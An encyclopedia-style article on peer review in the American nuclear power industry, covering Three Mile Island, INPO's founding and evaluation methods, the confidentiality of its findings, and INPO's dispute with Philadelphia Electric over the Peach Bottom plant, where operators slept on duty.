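# Industry peer review in nuclear power: INPO, WANO and the Davis-Besse corrosion

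## Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In peer review in nuclear power, a team that includes staff from other companies examines one company's plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs these reviews in the United States. The companies that run reactors founded it in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO gives its findings to the plant's owner in confidence. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took the method to other countries after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Former INPO leaders credit the system with much of the improvement in American plants since 1980. The case hardest to reconcile with that claim is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that corrosion had gone almost all the way through the reactor vessel head, the thick steel lid over the reactor core. The damage had been growing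 for years, and INPO, the federal regulator and the plant's own reviewers had all missed it. In 2025 and 2026 the subject drew new interest from people who propose that AI developers review one another in a similar way.

### Operators and their regulator

An operator is the company that holds the licence for a nuclear plant and runs it. It is responsible for the plant's safety, whoever else inspects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners, grants the licences, writes the safety rules and sends inspectors to check that operators follow them. Congress created the NRC in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been required both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the promotional work gradually damaged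 the older agency's credibility on safety. The licensing procedure dated from 1954 and had two steps. A company first got a permit to build, based on its safety analysis, and then got a licence to load fuel and run the plant once the finished plant met the requirements.

The operators were electric utilities. Private investors owned many of them, public bodies owned others, and a few were cooperatives. In 1979 most utilities were the only supplier in their region, so they did not compete for customers, and state commissions set the prices that the investor-owned companies could charge. The lack of competition made it easier to cooperate, since Duke Power in North Carolina lost no business if Consumers Power in Michigan learned to run its reactors better. A utility could also hope to pass the cost of safety work on to its customers, but only if the state commission agreed. This was a concern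 at the time, and President Jimmy Carter publicly urged the rate-setting agencies to let utilities recover safety spending promptly. INPO's chairman reminded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of this at a public meeting in March 1980. The meeting's transcript, the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is a good early record of how the founders understood their work.

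### The accident of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, had been in service only since 1978. It was a pressurised water reactor, designed by Babcock & Wilcox, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. Early on 28 March 1979, a fault in the cooling system made the pressure rise. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor scrammed (shut down rapidly and automatically). These were normal responses, but the valve then stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours while the core, which keeps producing heat after a shutdown, grew hotter.

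Emergency pumps came on automatically and would have kept the core covered, but the operators throttled them. A light on the control panel had gone off, and they thought this meant the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge also read high, so they thought the system held too much water rather than too little. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. In a 2012 review of reactor accidents, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found no injuries and no detectable radiation dose above the natural background among local residents.

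The crew's training had not prepared them for any of this. Under the NRC's rules, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a reactor operator needed a high-school education and two years' experience in power plants, at least one of them at a nuclear plant. The pass mark in the licensing examination was 70 percent, and candidates who barely passed did not have to take further training. The courses drilled trainees in set procedures for daily routine and minor malfunctions. They did not cover major accidents or faults outside those procedures.

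The relief valve failure at Three Mile Island had occurred in eleven other instances, the American Academy notes, but the industry had not shared the experience that could have warned the operators. The closest precedent was at Davis-Besse, the plant whose corrosion would embarrass the industry in 2002. In September 1977 the relief valve there stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, misled by the same kind of reading as the crew at Three Mile Island. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the crew shut off the leak after about twenty minutes, so there was no damage. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC each investigated, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered the core. Yet in the eighteen months between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident, neither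 the manufacturer nor the NRC told the other utilities how their operators should respond to such a failure.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human errors. It traced the operators' errors to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room, and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier events such as the one at Davis-Besse.

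Executives were partly responsible for this. According to the American Academy's summary, many utility managers before 1979 saw a nuclear plant as an asset like any coal-fired station. They watched its output, left daily operation to others, and did not ask whether the operators understood the plant.

The commission was just as critical of the NRC. The agency's large body of rules and documentation had led operators to believe that a plant was safe as long as it met the formal requirements. The commission wanted the agency completely restructured and its system of five commissioners abolished, but that system was kept. GAO, Congress's auditor, compared eight separate inquiries in *Three Mile Island* and reported the finding that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had considered most of them unimportant.

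Better regulation alone would not have addressed these findings, because part of the problem was treating regulation as enough. The commission therefore also recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. It called for accredited training institutions for operators and their immediate supervisors, independent evaluations of how well plants met the industry's standards, and a systematic way to collect and share operating experience (reports of faults and events at other plants). It suggested that INPO, which the utilities were by then setting up, might do the evaluations.

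### Hostages of each other

The utilities had started before the commission told them to. William S. Lee, the president of Duke Power and INPO's first chairman, told the NRC that the need had become clear to many in the industry in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident. His diagnosis matched Kemeny's. He said that "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned better.

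The best-known explanation for why the industry acted so quickly is in the title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. One company had had the accident, but every company faced the consequences. Lee complained to the commissioners that the NRC had since sent out a stream of bulletins, orders and proposed criteria, usually with tight deadlines and no priorities among them, and that one action plan under consideration would take an estimated 13,000 person-years of work. These demands applied even to utilities that had never damaged a core. After a second accident, they might have lost their licences, or at least any chance of new ones.

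The utilities also had a financial interest in one another's performance. Lee expected that a utility's response to INPO's recommendations would affect its ability to raise finance. The companies were forming a joint insurance scheme in which an accident at one member's plant could oblige the others to pay an additional premium. One of the INPO delegation said that, as a member of the scheme, he wanted to be sure "that my colleagues are just as good as I am". The utilities' reputations were linked too. Groups such as the Clamshell Alliance had been campaigning against nuclear plants before 1979, and a frightened public was unlikely to distinguish careful utilities from careless ones.

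Duke Power could run its reactors perfectly and still lose them because of another utility's mistake, so it had a stake in how a plant in Ohio or Florida trained its staff. Lee described the utilities as newly aware of "our interdependence one with the other across the nation with respect to safety".

If one plant's failings can hurt every company, every company also has a reason to keep those failings out of the newspapers. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, raised a related worry at the end of the March 1980 meeting, warning that industry groups that regulate themselves sometimes end up protecting the lowest common denominator.

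### INPO's first months

INPO started in December 1979, a date also given in *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025). The American Academy places its creation two weeks after the accident, but that is when Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission. INPO took temporary offices north of Atlanta and had 36 people by the following March, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It planned to have 200 by the end of 1980.

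The utilities raised the 1980 budget of $11 million among themselves. According to Lee in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, a company owed one point for joining, one for each plant site and half a point for each reactor, at about $39,000 a point. A utility with two reactors on a single site therefore owed three points, or some $117,000. Plant size made no difference, except that plants of 100 megawatts or less got special terms. These dues were small compared with the risk of a long shutdown, against which the companies were arranging insurance that would pay $2 million a week in its first year of cover. By March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused. The eligible companies included some whose first reactors were still under construction.

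The founders considered 107 candidates to run the institute and chose Eugene P. Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral known as Dennis. He had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and had also commanded the first nuclear-powered surface ship, according to Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018), an interview with his biographer. They deliberately picked someone from the nuclear navy because its reactors had an excellent safety record, and Three Mile Island had just shown that the industry's own methods were not good enough.

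Under Wilkinson, INPO would look for the best practice at any plant in the country and hold every plant to it, whereas the NRC's rules set only a minimum. He called these standards "benchmarks of excellence". He told the commissioners that nobody reaches 100 percent, but a manager whose standard is 90 percent will not even get 90. He also brought the navy's inspection system to INPO. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the navy's nuclear programme, had his own group examine ships' reactor crews from the beginning, and Wilkinson helped to set up formal inspection teams in about 1966. Their members served for perhaps three years and got noticeably better with practice, so INPO's teams were to have mostly permanent staff, with one or two people on loan from utilities for a year or two. The borrowed inspectors would bring recent experience of running a plant and go home having seen good and bad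 practice at many others.

More of Rickover's people followed. Zack Pate (2015), a later INPO chief executive who had worked for both admirals, counted 65 veterans of the programme among some 400 INPO employees around 1990. More than 20 of them had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser, and nine of the institute's top eleven executives came from the same background. He credits them with INPO's high standards, personal accountability and emphasis on putting safety first. Pate is praising his own service and institute, so his assessment needs some discounting, but the headcount shows the extent of the naval influence. Two retired admirals from Rickover's programme, Lando Zech and Kenneth Carr, also chaired the NRC in succession from 1986 to 1991. Pate remembers both as most helpful to INPO, though a sceptic might see that as a drawback in a regulator.

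Unlike a navy inspector, who reported within a chain of command that could order a captain to change, Wilkinson reported to a board of utility executives whose plants he was going to inspect. He told the NRC that it was not INPO's business to manage the plants for them.

The founders had also not settled how INPO would relate to the government and the public. Lee hoped that the NRC might one day accept INPO's certification in place of some of its own checks, much as it already accepted the engineering profession's code for pressure vessels. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, answered that the law required the agency to do its own work until it formally concluded that some other mechanism met the requirements. Wilkinson expected evaluation reports to be public, but Lee corrected him, saying that each report would go to the utility, which would decide whether to release it, and that every utility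 he had asked had said it would. The reports nevertheless became confidential. At the time of the meeting, INPO had completed one pilot evaluation, and its second, at the Farley plant in Alabama, was to begin the following Monday.

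## What happens in an INPO plant evaluation

Evaluations were still an experiment when the INPO team went to Farley in 1980. A decade later they were routine, and a team visited each operating plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The interval is now about two years. The most recent official account is in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), written for the convention's other member countries to review. INPO wrote the part about itself, dated January 2025, so it describes how INPO intends its evaluations to work. Outsiders cannot compare this account with what happened at a particular plant because the evaluation reports are confidential.

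### Before the visit

INPO already knows a good deal about a plant before the team arrives. Operators send it performance data every month and report faults and events as they occur. Since the second half of 2014, INPO staff called monitoring leaders have also followed the plants continuously between evaluations. Each is responsible for about six plants, looks for early signs of decline, and sends the managers of American plants a summary twice a quarter. Some members of the team may also visit in advance at an unusually busy time, such as a refuelling outage, when the reactor is shut down and much of the year's maintenance takes place.

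This information also determines how many people take part. Traditionally, a team had 18 to 25 members. The NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) explains that INPO began sending smaller teams to better plants in June 2018. A plant with an exemplary record might get only six people: the team leader, a specialist in how well the organisation worked, an INPO representative for the final meeting with the chief executive, and three industry peers, one of whom came from the plant under review. Weaker plants could still expect 18 to 25. INPO did its own assessment of the new format after the first four visits and concluded that it met the objectives of an evaluation.

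INPO justified the smaller teams partly by pointing out that WANO would still send a full team to each plant every four years. WANO's reviews replace every second INPO evaluation and use the same method and criteria, but their teams include people from other countries. For 2019, INPO scheduled 16 WANO reviews and 15 of the new INPO evaluations.

In 2021 INPO redesigned its own evaluations again and called them continuum site visits. The change took time, and the NRC's 2022 edition still lists 14 evaluations of the older type for that year. The smallest team now consists of the INPO employee who monitors the plant, an organisational specialist, the representative for the final meeting and one "industry host peer", apparently someone from the plant itself. INPO adds others if its monitoring suggests they are needed. If it adds none, the team may include nobody from another operator, unless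 a member of INPO's staff is on loan from one. This is far from the usual idea of peer review. The leader also already knows the plant well, which helps in interpreting the data but makes it harder to see the plant afresh.

Across all its programmes, INPO still depends heavily on borrowed staff. It expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, including evaluations. Others join INPO for 18 to 24 months, and they and the liaison staff make up about a third of its technical employees. INPO had about 375 employees, including those on loan. One reason for a company to lend a maintenance manager to a team is that he sees how another plant solves the problems he has at his own.

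### At the plant

The full teams examine nine areas: operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety. They also look at matters that no single department controls, such as equipment reliability, work planning and the use of operating experience. Throughout the visit they try to judge the plant's leadership and its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety.

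A central part of every evaluation takes place in the plant's training simulator, a replica of its control room. The reviewers watch operating crews deal with simulated faults and emergencies, and also watch the instructors. This is the closest a visitor can get to seeing how a crew would have handled something like the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. When the timing allows, the reviewers also observe startups and shutdowns, refuelling work, and fire and emergency drills.

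The team also draws evidence from the plant's records and internal checks. It examines the quality assurance and oversight programmes, through which the operator is supposed to find its own mistakes. It checks how managers responded to the previous evaluation and to the lessons INPO circulated from other plants. If the team finds something worrying, INPO can widen the review or add people during the evaluation.

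Much of this evidence concerns how people work and manage, and the NRC learned in the 1980s that such evidence has limits. Its own Performance Appraisal Teams examined how managers controlled operations, maintenance, testing and other activities. NRC staff responsible for these inspections told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar but more comprehensive. The NRC carried out ten of the inspections in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing much the same work.

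One of the remaining inspections took place at Davis-Besse in July and August 1984. It did not reveal that the plant was vulnerable to the series of equipment failures and operator errors that later disabled its feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. The NRC decided that its inspectors also needed to examine the hardware, and replaced the management inspections with detailed studies of individual safety systems. INPO's evaluations covered more than the NRC's inspections had, including engineering, so the failure is not direct evidence against them, but it showed that inspectors could spend weeks studying a plant's management and miss problems with its equipment.

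### Excellence and compliance

The reviewers compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives and criteria. Each objective describes what a plant should achieve in an area of work, and its criteria describe what good performance involves. According to the NRC's 2026 report, the objectives and criteria cover 15 areas. INPO writes them with help from the operators, and it published the current version jointly with WANO so that reviewers around the world would use the same standards. INPO makes no allowance for a company's circumstances. If a labour agreement prevents a plant from meeting a criterion, the company has to resolve the problem.

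The criteria follow Wilkinson's aim of holding every plant to the best practice in the country, and reviewers also draw on what they have seen elsewhere. If a plant meets every requirement, an NRC inspector has no violation to report, even if another plant does the job much better. INPO reviewers can still give that plant a long list of criticisms. INPO lets the operator decide how to improve.

This approach gives reviewers more room for judgement than an inspector has and lets them raise a problem before anyone has written a rule about it. It also makes their conclusions harder to verify, because two experienced people can disagree about whether a supervisor is demanding enough, but they should agree about whether a required test took place.

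INPO's findings are confidential, so this example is invented. A team watches four simulated emergencies, and the crew keeps the reactor within its safety limits every time. In two of them, however, the shift manager, whose main job is to oversee the whole plant, helps a colleague restart a pump. While he is busy, nobody notices for several minutes that a water tank is running low. An inspector checking only whether the crew met the test's requirements would have nothing to report. The INPO team might still write that shift managers get involved in individual tasks during emergencies and lose track of the plant as a whole. It would describe both cases and suggest a cause, perhaps that instructors have been praising crews for speed and have never told a manager to stand back.

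Sometimes a team finds that a plant has broken a federal rule or failed to report a defect. INPO's policy is to tell the operator first, so that the operator can report the matter to the NRC. If the operator does not, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out.

### The exit meeting and the rating

At the end, the team presents its results to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. The meeting also covers safety culture and often includes impressions that the reviewers could not yet support with much evidence. The NRC's 2026 report describes these comments as "often intuitive". They are meant to warn the chief executive about a problem before it affects the plant's performance. A regulator would find it much harder to pass on a hunch, because its findings can lead to penalties and it may have to defend them in public.

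The written report lists the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement", which INPO calls "areas of concern" after a continuum site visit. According to the NRC's 2022 edition, the final version of a plant evaluation includes the operator's response to each area and the specific corrective actions it commits to. In the invented case, the operator might promise to change its simulator training and have a senior manager watch an exercise every month. INPO's department managers add their own assessments of the plant in 13 areas and predict how its performance will change over the next six months. Since 2020, teams have also judged whether the plant is likely to sustain its performance, partly by considering whether its staff recognise and correct their own mistakes.

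INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5. The NRC's 2019 and 2022 editions define 1 as exemplary and 5 as the level at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". Even a 5 does not legally require the plant to shut down, since only the NRC can order that, but the rating matters to the company's insurers and to other chief executives. INPO reports that the number of plants in the lower categories has fallen substantially. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the individual ratings.

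The next team checks whether the promised changes worked. Until then, the monitoring leader discusses progress with the plant's managers, and INPO gives closer attention and more help to plants it considers a higher risk. INPO also evaluates the companies' head offices every six years, because decisions about budgets, staffing and major repairs may be outside a plant manager's control. It follows up on each head-office evaluation after two and a half to three years.

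### Training, operating experience and assistance

INPO's evaluations of training lead to a decision to grant or refuse accreditation. In 1985 the industry set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training under INPO, partly to raise training standards, which had looked poor after Three Mile Island. To obtain accreditation, an operator first evaluates its own training programmes, and a team from INPO and other companies then examines them at the plant. The programmes cover control room operators and their supervisors, maintenance workers, chemistry and radiation protection technicians, and engineers.

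The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit a training programme. INPO convenes and supports the board but does not control its decisions. Five members sit at a time, and no more than two may represent utilities. According to the NRC's 2019 edition, the pool of members includes people nominated by the NRC. The board can grant accreditation, put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years. NRC staff may observe the board's sessions, and the agency accepts accreditation as a way for operators to meet its training requirements. For training, this fulfilled William Lee's hope in 1980 that INPO's certification might replace some government checks. The NRC relied less on INPO's plant evaluations. It reduced its own management inspections in the 1980s because of them, but in 1991 GAO found no evidence that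 the agency was relying on them in place of its own inspections.

Sharing operating experience is meant to prevent a repeat of the silence that followed the Davis-Besse incident of 1977. Operators now enter events in a shared database. They must submit a preliminary record of the most urgent events within six working days but have up to 90 days for routine ones. INPO's analysts look for events that could happen elsewhere and publish the lessons in four levels of report. Levels 3 and 4 inform operators about important events and trends. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that, according to the NRC's 2026 report, every member must follow. Evaluation teams check whether the plant's response has been effective.

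A 1989 case illustrates how quickly INPO reports events to other operators. That June, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. While trying to find and fix it, maintenance workers connected a cable in the wrong place and cut power to two pumps that circulate water through the reactor, which forced the operator to shut the reactor down. INPO sent the other operators a report on 27 September. In December, NRC staff identified a need for their own notice, but dropped the idea when they found that INPO had already covered the subject. GAO counted about 12 such decisions over two years, when the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year.

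Operators can also ask INPO for help with a particular problem. INPO then sends its own staff and someone from a plant that does that work especially well. The visitors leave a written report, usually with suggested methods and plans for improvement. INPO gives priority to weaker plants and sometimes proposes a visit itself.

INPO also organises technical reviews of problems that affect many plants, which typically involve a week of preparation and a week on site. In autumn 2016, for example, it noticed an increase in events caused by weaknesses in operators' basic skills. Its teams made more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to watch operators in training and at work. INPO says that these visits, and a report it sent to all operators, led to a lasting improvement. That is plausible, but the visits and the report came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The visits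 also went to plants that were contributing to the increase, and some of these might have improved anyway.

### What the public can see

The evaluation report goes to the operator and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities set up together. The public does not see the report or the rating, and members may not share them outside their companies. INPO's reports on operating experience and the plant-specific details of accreditation reviews are also confidential.

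The NRC has limited access to INPO's evaluation reports. In August 1990, after members of Congress had asked about INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the agency instructed its resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants, to read every evaluation of their plant. They were to compare it with the NRC's own conclusions and make sure the operator had reported any significant safety problem. But they could not take the report away, copy it or use it as the basis for regulatory action. NRC staff could not give GAO any example of an evaluation that had led the agency to pursue a safety problem, and they described INPO's findings as very general. They also said resident inspectors usually knew about significant problems already.

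INPO's officials gave GAO several reasons for this secrecy. People at a plant would speak less openly if they expected to read about their mistakes in a newspaper. A company facing public criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting legal requirements, the attitude INPO was founded to change. A list of shortcomings measured against a standard of excellence could also make a good plant look dangerous. In March 1990 a federal court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's operating experience reports from the public. The court accepted that the NRC would be less effective if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality.

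GAO objected that when the NRC decided against issuing a notice because INPO had already warned the industry, the public lost a warning it could otherwise have read. The basic facts of a serious event were often available anyway, since operators must report such events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, but the public could not read INPO's analysis of what other plants should learn from the event. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

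Independent researchers have also had difficulty reaching INPO. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study of worker safety for a presidential commission on nuclear waste, called the industry's self-regulation impressive. Its team had only eight weeks for the work and could not get access to anyone at INPO in that time.

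## Why operators act on confidential findings

INPO cannot fine an operator or close its plant, and because its reports are confidential, it cannot use publicity to put pressure on a company either. A chief executive could ignore an evaluation he disliked. The main reason not to is that a bad rating also reaches others who can put pressure on him: the heads of other utilities, the company's insurer, sometimes his own board and, in the background, the NRC. Outsiders can rarely see how well this works, since a company that gives way in private leaves little evidence. The exception is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where many letters from the dispute are now public. The plant's owner received INPO's warnings for more than two years without solving the problem, until the NRC shut the plant in 1987.

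### Who sees a bad rating

The utilities' chief executives meet every year behind closed doors, and INPO's chief executive shows them each plant's rating, by name. Rees describes these meetings in *Hostages of Each Other* and treats them as central to INPO's influence. A chief executive trained in law or finance may not be able to judge a finding about valve labels, but he understands that his plant has a 5 and his neighbour's has a 1. He can't easily dismiss the rating as a regulator's pedantry, because his own industry helped write the criteria and lent staff to the evaluation team. The other executives also have a stake in how he responds, as Rees's title implies.

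In what Rees calls "communitarian regulation", companies develop a shared idea of what a responsible operator does and put enough pressure on one another to follow it. On this account, executives comply partly out of pride and shame and partly because they have accepted the standard as their own. The obvious weakness is that executives who think the reviewers are wrong have little reason to feel ashamed.

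Operators also have a financial incentive to act. The utilities' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plant itself and part of the cost of replacement electricity while a reactor is out of service. Poor operation makes both losses more likely. NEIL made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of cover, and Peach Bottom's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, told INPO to start sending them to NEIL in November 1984. According to GAO, the companies that insured plants against liability claims did not receive the reports. NEIL is generally understood to charge less for plants with good ratings, so a poor evaluation can raise a company's costs even though INPO has no power to fine it.

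If the chief executive is part of the problem, INPO can take the matter to the directors who employ him. This is a drastic step because INPO depends on his cooperation.

Finally, operators act on INPO's findings because the weaknesses its reviewers notice may later lead to an NRC violation, fine or shutdown order. Rees argues that INPO owed much of its authority to the regulator behind it. Without the NRC, a low rating would have meant only embarrassment at the annual meeting and perhaps a higher insurance premium.

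### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom had two working reactors on the Susquehanna River, near the Maryland border. Austin, the president and chief operating officer of Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC the file on the dispute (Austin, 1988). It consists mainly of a long letter from Zack Pate, then INPO's president, to a committee of the company's board, with copies of INPO's earlier warnings attached. Pate was making a case against the company's management and chose documents that supported it. But the attachments were written at the time of the events, and Austin conceded that the plant had a record of problems.

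INPO's December 1984 evaluation found that performance was declining. At the exit meeting, the team gave the chief executive a page of comments that it described as subjective and had left out of the evaluation report. The most serious criticism was on that page. INPO saw a "pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors to confront, correct, counsel" their staff, and the plant's managers believed that headquarters might overrule them if they tried. Anyone who read only the official report, as NEIL did, would have learned of many separate faults but not of this explanation for them.

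The next team came early, in December 1985, and recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of which concerned how people did their work. Some operators outside the control room were reading unauthorised material on duty and seldom reported faulty equipment. INPO rated the plant 5, a category it then called "marginal". It had evaluated 44 plants since its last visit to Peach Bottom and had rated only three others that low.

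The company's managers had studied the findings and came to the exit meeting on 7 January 1986 ready to dispute them. They won the argument on four or five points, and the discussion stayed on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to the chairman and chief executive, James Everett, that even if a fifth of the deficiencies were mistaken, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more than most plants. He said nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change and told his organisation so. INPO had also questioned whether Philadelphia Electric was keeping the commitment that came with membership.

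Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He said his managers had challenged the debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections. He accepted that the plant's operation needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO's teams rated the plant among the best.

A small INPO team went back in April 1986 and saw improvements in several areas. But it also saw a shift technical adviser, whose job was to give the control room engineering advice, creep up behind the man operating the running reactor and kick him behind the knee, making his legs buckle. That month Pate met Everett and Austin privately about another problem. Operators had mishandled control rods in March, and the company had not trained them on similar mistakes at other plants. INPO had been set up largely to prevent this kind of failure to learn from other plants.

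The NRC was sending much the same message. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and complained that the operations staff were generally complacent. In its periodic assessment, issued the same month, it criticised management as defensive. The agency's most senior official wrote to Everett, and in November he and the NRC's chairman met Everett in private.

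Philadelphia Electric responded to the criticism with an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one after a meeting with the NRC in August 1986. It put the manager of Limerick, its newer and better-rated plant, in charge of operations at both plants, and it reorganised its senior nuclear management at the end of the year. Austin later admitted that none of these measures had changed attitudes at the older plant.

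INPO also misjudged the plant. After another early evaluation in October 1986, it raised the rating from 5 to 4. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom the following March, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that day that NRC investigators believed operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, which means the sleeping had begun by about the time INPO raised the rating. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak supervision but did not discover its worst result. Reviewers visit for two weeks, and the crew knows they are there.

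Six engineers from General Electric did discover it. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986, one for each shift, to help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one crew kept an engineer away from the controls. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

### The shutdown and the letter to the board

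The report reached the NRC's regional office on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). A week later the agency gave the company 36 hours to shut Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. Stello, the NRC's executive director, told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that investigators had first checked the allegations. Operators had at times left the control room area unattended, slept there, or played video games.

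Everett then asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company made little use of the panel, and in August it sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly reviewed with them. Later that month, Pate briefed a committee of the company's board at the committee's request. He told the directors that the plan contained many necessary steps and might well satisfy the NRC, but that headquarters had not changed its approach to running nuclear plants. Without that change, he expected any improvement at Peach Bottom to fade.

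Austin came to Atlanta on 10 September to rebut this. He said an outside consultant had studied the question in depth and found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the president of the consulting firm called Pate and told him that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks before. Pate thought the company's leaders could not, or would not, face the problem, but he did not accuse Everett or Austin of dishonesty.

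On 14 September they presented their view in public to the NRC's commissioners, who rejected it. An NRC spokesman called chairman Lando Zech's response "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin told a member of the industry panel that the company had expected roughly that reaction.

INPO evaluated the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. At another exit meeting in October, Everett asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate thought that moving the same managers into new positions would change very little.

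By December INPO had heard that the misconduct was worse than the company had admitted, and Pate asked to see its internal investigation. Austin resisted, then let one INPO manager read the material at headquarters. The material was a seven-inch stack of interview records with no written analysis. Individual witnesses alleged that everyone in a control room had been asleep, that licensed operators had had rubber-band fights, and that a worker had slept on a table under a coat in the radioactive waste control room. Pate wanted the company to analyse these allegations properly.

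Pate wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the behaviour of the shifts "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and placed overall responsibility with the corporate nuclear organisation. Operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. Pate thought that bringing in one new executive from outside would not be enough. The company also planned to add layers of monitors and advisers, partly because it believed the NRC wanted them. Pate objected that they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge.

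Pate sent enough copies of the letter for every director and asked Philadelphia Electric to give it to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned Peach Bottom, and the NRC's chairman and two other senior officials. The company sent it to the NRC on 29 January. Austin wrote in his covering letter that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues", but he also accepted, on behalf of top management, full responsibility for the company's inadequate response.

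Five days later he resigned, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Everett was still chairman and chief executive when the company issued the *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, in which he told employees that they could not address the plant's leadership and culture in isolation. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania to the NRC (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette had replaced him as chief executive by August. According to an NRC memorandum of March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, the company had new managers at every level from the shifts to the chief executive, about half of them from outside. The company had also begun to promote people for performance instead of seniority.

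### INPO or the NRC?

Before the shutdown, neither INPO nor the NRC had persuaded Philadelphia Electric to change enough. INPO had given the plant its lowest rating. Rees's description suggests that Everett's fellow executives saw this rating at the annual meeting; if so, their disapproval was not enough either. The NRC's warnings and $200,000 fine were also insufficient.

The shutdown order was different because of its cost. Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years, until the NRC approved a restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the company had by then spent about $250 million on modifications, replacement power and its share of a further fine. The whole fine was only $1.25 million, though it was the largest the NRC had ever imposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*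 reported that in 1988 the agency had also proposed penalties of $500 to $1,000 for 33 individual operators, the first time it had fined individuals. INPO had no sanction comparable to the NRC's shutdown order or fines.

The timing suggests that INPO's letter helped force out the top management. Austin had kept his job through ten months of shutdown and a public rebuke from the NRC, but he left 23 days after Pate wrote the letter. However, the NRC had also been blaming headquarters. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists corporate management's failure to identify and correct the problem among the concerns behind the original order. The company was already looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work when Austin forwarded the letter. Pate had suspected that the NRC might approve the August plan, but it did not.

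Most likely, the NRC forced the company to change and INPO made it harder for the company to exempt its senior executives. Pate could give the directors a detailed history of what their executives had been told and when. But both reactors were shut when the directors read it, and Pate had asked that the official who could keep them shut read it too. That fits Rees's view that INPO's authority rests on the NRC's. It gives less support to the hope that peer review alone can bring a stubborn company into line.

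### The case for secrecy and the case against

INPO's officials defended confidentiality mainly by arguing that people speak more freely in private and become defensive in public. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants drew on candid comments from plant employees, who might well have chosen their words differently for publication. INPO also told GAO that disclosure would put it in the position of a regulator, when its job was to encourage and assist.

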